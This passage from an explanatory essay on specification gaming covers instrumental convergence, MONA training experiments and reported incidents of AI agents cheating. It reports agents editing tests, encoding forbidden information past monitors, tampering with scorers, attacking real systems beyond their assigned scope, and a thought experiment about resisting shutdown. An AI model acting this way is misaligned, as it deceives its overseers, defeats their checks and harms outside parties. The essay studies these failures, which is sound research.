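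The problem arises when a system searches a rich domain for ways to reach a goal that people can't state precisely. Noughts and crosses is simple enough that designers who forbid a program to play in the centre can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them is equivalent. In chess nobody can check every line of play, but the rules define winning exactly, so programmers don't need an endless series of patches to say what they want. Arbital notes that businesses behave like such a system when a new law bans a profitable practice and they switch to the closest legal one.

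Searching also makes gaps in a rule more serious. Suppose 50 objectionable plans score higher than the approved one, and the designers' rule has a 95% chance of catching each of them, independently of the others. A system that picked one of the 50 at random would get past the rule 5% of the time. But the chance that the rule catches all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so a system that searches through all of them will find a gap about 92% of the time.

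Arbital therefore recommends listing what a system may do instead of what it may not, as in the last row of the table. That list would exclude the forgeries, but it would also exclude harmless plans, such as making 150 diamonds by recycling unused methane from the reactor's exhaust.

Paul Christiano commented under the entry that he didn't expect anyone to build a system that maximises a goal with improvised penalties for bad solutions, because such a design looked "totally doomed". He thought sensible developers would avoid systems that maximise an explicitly defined goal, and he preferred agents that act on human approval. Yudkowsky suspected that, once their details were worked out, those agents would also maximise something over a rich set of options.

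Researchers still propose penalties, though for systems that have already learned unwanted behavior. *IR³* (2026) deals with *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. It separates a language model's reward into a clean part and a part that comes from hacking. Developers can then retrain the model on the clean part alone, subtract the hacking part as a penalty, or set a ceiling on it. With a ceiling, the penalty grows automatically while hacking is above the limit and shrinks when hacking falls below it. These methods can only target hacks the analysis has identified, and because the ceiling applies to the average, some individual answers can still involve hacking.

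### Resources and continued operation

In the example, the forbidden plan had the highest score because I chose the numbers that way.

 

Such plans can also be expected to score well because some intermediate goals improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue these intermediate goals, a tendency that *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls *instrumental convergence*.

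Continued operation is one such goal. Suppose a computer makes two diamonds a day for a project that lasts 100 days, and its operators plan to switch it off after 60. If it lets them, it makes 120 diamonds, and if it prevents them, it makes 200. Preventing the shutdown would also increase its output if it made paperclips or calculated digits of pi. The computer can therefore have a reason to keep running without valuing its own survival, as long as it values a result that it can increase by running for longer.

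Resources are useful for a similar reason, since matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any goal. A definite goal may not remove the incentive to acquire them, as with the AI that had to solve the Riemann Hypothesis. In Bostrom's example, an AI that has to make exactly 32 paperclips might use extra resources to check repeatedly that it has done so. Suppose the first check raises its confidence from 99% to 99.9% and the second raises it to 99.99%. The gains shrink from 0.9 percentage points to 0.09 but never reach zero, so the AI keeps checking if checks have no drawback and it has nothing better to do. If each check had a drawback that outweighed any gain below 0.1 percentage points, the AI would stop after the first.

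Bostrom states other limits on the argument. An agent may have little reason to gather resources if it lacks the technology to acquire them easily or use them, or if its rivals have already taken them. People also can't use the argument to predict which particular actions an agent will take, because a very intelligent agent may think of actions they haven't.

The argument also doesn't apply when none of a system's available actions are relevant. A chess program protects its king and captures pieces because both help with most ways of winning, which is a kind of instrumental convergence. But no legal move gives the program more processors or stops someone from switching off the computer. The program never compares a future in which it keeps running with one in which it doesn't, and searching more moves ahead won't change that. The argument applies to an agent that can spend money, run code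 or influence people, and whose world model covers the effects of being switched off.

### A chess program that protects its bishop

During the 2012 debate over tools and agents, one commenter defended prohibitions with an example from chess. A programmer could patch a chess program to move its light-squared bishop out of danger whenever the bishop is threatened, unless its king is in check. The commenter expected the patch to be short compared with the rest of the program, and saw no reason why the program would come to want to behave as if the patch weren't there.

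Yudkowsky replied that the patch is much harder to specify than it sounds in English. The programmer has to decide whether the program should assume that its opponent also values the bishop. The program may also need to account for an opponent who knows about the patch and plans attacks around it, or who perhaps works it out after a few games. A program like Deep Blue saves time by skipping lines of play that it predicts one side will avoid, which is simplest when whatever is good for one player is equally bad for the other. Its method of scoring positions also assumes that only the outcome of the game matters. If the bishop has a value of its own, the programmer may have to rework both. Yudkowsky therefore objected to the word "hardwiring", since no line of code has more force than any other and calling a rule hardwired doesn't make it easier to specify.

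The commenter answered that the program would assume its opponent doesn't know about the patch and won't find out. The scoring would stay the same, and the extra rule would take over only when the bishop was under threat. The aim was to add a crude rule, give up consistency and observe that the program doesn't rebel, rather than to build a consistent maximiser with a new objective. The commenter saw no obligation to build only consistent AIs. They accepted that the result might be stupid in some ways and easy for people to manipulate, but thought that a consistent maximiser could be harder to build and more dangerous.

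Both have a point. The patch is easy to write if the programmer accepts worse play. Suppose an enemy pawn attacks the bishop and the queen at once. The ordinary program saves the queen and loses the bishop, worth 3 points, while the patched program saves the bishop and loses the queen, worth 9. An opponent who discovers this can use it in every game. But the patched program is still useful, and it follows the rule.

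Whether the program would work around the rule depends on its world model. If its search predicts its future moves as though the patch didn't exist, the program has no reason to avoid triggering the patch. If the search predicts those moves correctly, it can show that the patch will lose the queen, and the program may exchange the bishop for another piece before the opponent threatens it. That would be a nearest unblocked strategy, and it requires only an accurate forecast and an objective that still counts only winning. The programmer of a chess engine can decide whether its forecasts include the patch, but a general agent with a good world model may learn about its own restrictions the same way it learns about everything else.

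### Training on approved steps

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training by trial and error, an agent gets credit for a step partly on the basis of rewards that arrive later. It can therefore learn long plans that nobody taught it, including reward hacks that take several steps. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes how training assigns credit:

- ordinary training: credit for a step = its own reward + later rewards
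- MONA: credit for a step = its own reward + an overseer's approval

The overseer estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what the step leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but training favours only those whose steps look good to the overseer in advance. The overseer doesn't have to recognise a hack, because a step that only prepares for one earns no extra reward.

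Farquhar and colleagues contrast MONA with training against a monitor. They imagine an agent that is learning to make money with a computer and discovers that it can send out ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code, and the developers penalise the agent. Ordinary training may then teach it to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. This is another example of the nearest unblocked strategy. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra approval, even if the overseer has never thought about compression.

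The MONA paper reports experiments in three settings. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not thoroughness, and this score counted a tenth as much as the score for the code. Suppose thorough and trivial tests are equally correct, so each earn 0.1. Suppose also that the model's code passes 60% of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the code's score to the credit for the tests, so thorough tests get 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and trivial ones get 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. MONA credits the tests only with their own score, which is 0.1 in both cases, so the model has no incentive to make them trivial.

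After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. Given a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. It earned a lower reward in training but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The setting was somewhat artificial, since the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

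In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded answer every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, but the ordinarily trained model scored higher because it had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality from Welsh to English, the summary described the same finances more negatively.

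A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the average penalty was below 0.002 out of 1 for both models, so it did not distinguish them. The penalty also did not cause the model to hide the information. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the model still used tone instead. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

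The third setting was a simple game on a 4×4 grid, in which an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final figures from the data that the original researchers released. The ordinarily trained agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did what the designers wanted 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the agent never cheated and did what they wanted 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA with an agent that always cheated, and it learned to stop.

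### What approval costs

Training with MONA keeps a system from using some good methods as well as bad ones. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a system trained with MONA would have had difficulty producing that move, because an overseer could not have predicted its value. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose reward hacks developers could usually detect and correct.

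Still, approval allows more than a list of permitted methods does. People often find it easier to judge a plan than to invent one, so an overseer can approve the methane-recycling plan on first seeing it. An agent guided by approval can deal with obstacles its designers didn't foresee, provided the overseer can see why its response makes sense. This weakens the third premise, because the agent may be able to think of a forbidden method even if training gave it no incentive to use that method. The need for approval also limits how reliable the agent can be, since some obstacles may require a method whose value nobody can see beforehand.

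MONA can't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns a stored answer. Developers therefore need to keep steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate. An agent may also follow an approved process only in appearance. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes agents that call a search tool as required but then guess the answer from what they already know. Besides MONA, the survey's remedies include checking and rewarding individual uses of a tool, and strictly constraining how the agent does the task.

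Multi-step hacking can return if approval depends on results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and based approval on how well that copy's decision scored. The model being trained then learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again.

Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the ideal overseer in the camera game with simple programs trained on examples to predict good behaviour and cheating. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time. Most of the tests were single runs, and none lasted more than 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the result may reflect an overseer too weak to teach the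 agent anything. Longer training could make the agent more competent or bring the cheating back.

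## What AI agents do when the intended method fails

A conventional chess engine that is losing keeps making legal moves, because those are its only options. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) describes how one such engine, Stockfish 8, examines 10 to 100 million positions a second on an ordinary computer and works backwards from them to choose a move. If every line it examines leads to defeat, it plays the least bad move it found.

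An AI agent that plays chess by typing commands into a computer can do more than choose moves. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues told language-model agents to win against a chess engine far too strong for them. Some reasoning models, which write out their working before they act, tampered with the game without any hint to do so. Other models did so only after the researchers told them that ordinary play wouldn't work. A chess engine's objective is also to win, but it can only choose moves, while the agents could act on the computer running the game.

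### Programming tasks with no honest solution

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made cheating easy to count in *ImpossibleBench* by setting programming tasks that nobody can complete honestly. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench (a set of short problems), and used a language model to alter the tests that check the code so that they contradicted the written task description. In one problem, the description implies that the answer for one input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. In another version of the benchmark, the tests require both the right answer and a wrong one.

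The researchers told the agents to follow the description and not to change the tests. An agent could pass only by breaking these instructions, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers also checked that the project's original fix failed the altered tests. Agents had up to ten attempts and learned after each one which tests they had failed.

OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a single altered answer, but on only 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, it cheated 54% of the time, OpenAI's o3 49% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 50%. These rates came from the strictest of several sets of instructions, which told the agent to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. Zhong and colleagues also varied the conditions:

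| Tasks with contradictory tests | Change | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Stricter instructions | From 92% to 1% |
| SWE-bench | Stricter instructions | From 66% to 54% |
| SWE-bench | An option to stop and call for a person | From 54% to 9% |

Strict instructions almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems but had much less effect on large projects. They also worked less well for o3, which still cheated on 33% of the short problems. Giving o3 the option to call for a person reduced its cheating rate on SWE-bench from 49% to 12%, but the same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

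Hiding the tests from agents brought cheating close to zero but worsened their performance on the ordinary benchmark. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored that performance. Read-only access was particularly effective at reducing cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but agents could still cheat in other ways.

### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

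Cheating can also make an agent's abilities hard to measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, the longest of which take a person about a day.

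METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depends on how METR counts those runs:

| How METR counts a run with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
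| As a failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

It is not safe to assume that a model that cheated could not have done the task honestly, as counting cheating as failure does, or that the shortcut is equivalent to doing the task, as counting it as success does. Excluding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks, which implies that METR had found cheating in every run it had for them. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

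METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI's monitoring to catch it. METR would be more worried by a future model that seemed much better behaved, since it might have learned to avoid detection. A falling cheating rate is therefore reassuring only if the monitoring can still detect cheating.

### Leaving the assigned scope

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat in evaluations of cyber skills, without being prompted to. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. In one case described by CyberScoop, AISI had misconfigured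 a task so that it was impossible to solve, like the tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, and the model kept trying to cheat.

A week after AISI published these findings, one of its tests led to real attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute tests agents under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions.

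Agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves the break-in. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of the 19 events, wrote that the prompt identified the networks agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. AISI meant everything outside the simulated networks to be off limits. An agent might have thought the short list of off-limits systems was complete, although the prompt also identified the permitted targets.

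AISI later tested this kind of behaviour entirely in simulation. On 28 September, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or services the target relies on.

AISI's finding concerns only one kind of attack. OpenAI found in its own evaluations that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both results could be right if Astra obeys more restrictions in general but is more able, or more inclined, to complete this kind of attack.

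### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to an early account reported by The Decoder, they did so to steal the solutions to a benchmark. Two members of METR's staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about the motive.

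In the ExploitGym benchmark, an agent's task is to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a flag. In a sizeable minority of the tasks, the specified weakness can't be used to do this, though the benchmark's developers hadn't intended that. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them, many with impossible tasks, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack.

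Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they no longer needed to steal answers. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the automatic scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not included that check, and the agents could have passed with the flags they already had. Instead they spent days looking for ways to make a flag appear legitimate or to interfere with the scoring, and the attack grew out of this work. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that the agents' most common stated reason for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Others were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for passwords and computing resources to share.

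The agents' written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. But one agent called it malicious and refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan that involved deceiving people. Some also took part in experiments that put their own task at risk to get information for the group. That doesn't fit an agent that cares only about its own score, although several of them believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing a flag too early.

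The investigation had serious limits. METR relied on AI agents to read most of the records, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published report. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt. Most of the rest came from an internal model that OpenAI had since deactivated, so METR could not test what it would have done with different instructions.

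### Result, habit or misunderstanding

An agent may leave the intended method because it predicts that another will produce the result. It may instead be repeating a kind of action that a faulty scorer rewarded in training. Or it may have misunderstood what its users allow.

Researchers can test whether an agent cheated because it misunderstood its instructions by stating the limits more plainly and changing nothing else. If the agent keeps cheating, an unclear instruction wasn't the main cause. If it stops, the result is harder to interpret, because an agent that pursues a goal but also gives some weight to its instructions would also stop.

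Researchers can test whether an agent cheats to get a result or out of habit by adapting the outcome-devaluation experiment, in which rats learned that a food they had worked for was no longer worth having. They would keep the agent's limits the same and tell it, truthfully, that passing no longer counts or that an honest report of failure earns full marks. An agent that cheats in order to pass should then stop, while one that cheats out of habit should continue. *ImpossibleBench* comes close to this by letting the agent call for a person, which gives it another acceptable way to finish. But this option also makes it clearer that the researchers want to hear about faulty tests, so the large fall in cheating has two possible causes.

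Misunderstanding explains part of the evidence. GPT-5's fall from 92% to 1% on short problems suggests that, under looser instructions, it often assumed the user wanted the tests to pass, as is often true in ordinary software work. Anthropic describes four incidents in cybersecurity evaluations in which its Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. An agent that believed this had little reason to think it could harm anyone. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* also quotes AISI as uncertain about when the agent in the institute's own July incident understood that its actions were real.

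It can't explain everything, though. More than 79% of the cheating by Claude models on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks consisted mainly of editing tests, which the instructions plainly forbade. METR (2025) had already concluded from models' written reasoning that the models knew their cheating was not what users intended and did it anyway. In the title of an October 2026 follow-up on Mythos 5, AISI called the July events "alignment failures", which suggests it didn't attribute them to the test conditions alone.

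A model may know that an action is forbidden and still take it out of habit. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. One would expect this from a learned response, but a model may also weigh options without writing them down. Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. If runs in which agents used the boards tended to score well, training would have strengthened the behaviour.

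The best evidence that agents pursue a result comes from the Hugging Face agents, which held back their flags because they wrongly predicted that the scorer would reject them. They then tried several new approaches to deal with the check they expected. An agent with a simple habit of submitting whatever looked like an answer would have submitted its flag and passed. AISI explained its own incident in a similar way, attributing the behaviour to an agent persistently pursuing the objective it had been given, as IT Brief UK reports.

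These agents pursued a passing score rather than the break-in that the benchmark was meant to measure. They may have learned that aim from flawed rewards, even if they then pursued it by planning. Developers could check this by training one copy of a model with scorers it can fool and another with repaired scorers, then giving both the same impossible tasks. If only the first copy cheats, it learned to do so from the flawed rewards. Devaluing the passing score for that copy would then show whether it had learned an aim or a routine.

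### Models that don't use all their ability

Other experiments suggest that language models are often rather poor at pursuing goals. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model applies its abilities to a goal that somebody gives it:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

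In one task, the model has three to five blocks and must build the highest possible tower from two of them. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but a typical measurement is wrong by several per cent, so repeated measurements help. The researchers first test how well the model measures a block when that is its only job, and use the errors to estimate how high its towers would be if it fully used that ability. If random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, the estimate is 17 cm, and the model's actual towers average 16 cm, its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it fully uses the ability it has.

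Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of the task, though they were more careful when it was the whole task. Prompts that encouraged them to try hard helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, so close to 1 that the researchers couldn't be sure they fell short.

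A system that pursued the tallest tower by whatever method worked would be unlikely to skip a measurement that carried no penalty. But the models tested were those available in spring 2025, and reasoning models were left out because they often made up the environment's responses. The agents that spent days on ExploitGym's scorer were far more persistent. A model that makes little effort can also cheat, since editing a test is quicker than repairing a program. It could therefore score badly on Everitt's measure and still cheat often.

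A high score would not be entirely good either. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles require people to pursue goals only partially, such as by trying to make money but not through fraud. The measure also covers only the goal the researchers set. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success becomes weaker evidence of a system's goal as systems become more capable, because performing well may also serve a different goal.

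### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If an agent's failures came from pursuing the wrong goal, it should tend to fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and dividing their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and *variance* is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that answers 13 every time has a bias² of 9 and no variance. A model that answers 7 and 13 equally often has no bias and a variance of 9. Both have a total error of 9, but only the first always errs in the same direction. The researchers call variance divided by total error the *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

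Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks including science questions, SWE-bench and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors became. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so they also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were clearly more incoherent.

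Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They conclude that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals becomes relatively more important.

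The Hugging Face agents do not fit this forecast well, since hundreds of them worked towards the same end for days. But they were a small share of the agents that OpenAI launched, and people investigated them because they had done something dramatic. The measurements cover errors in results, not in aims. Ten agents that all want to fool a scorer may look incoherent because they try ten different tricks and fail in different ways, and an agent that fools the scorer completely makes no error by this measure.

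The same arithmetic applies to cheating. If an honest run scores 0, a cheating run scores 1, and p is the share of runs in which an agent cheats on a given task, then the bias² is p², the variance is p(1 − p), and the error-incoherence is 1 − p. If GPT-5 had a 76% chance of cheating on every altered SWE-bench task, its incoherence would be 24%. If it always cheated on 76% of the tasks and never on the rest, its incoherence would be zero. The overall cheating rate is the same in both cases, so researchers would have to run each task many times to tell them apart.
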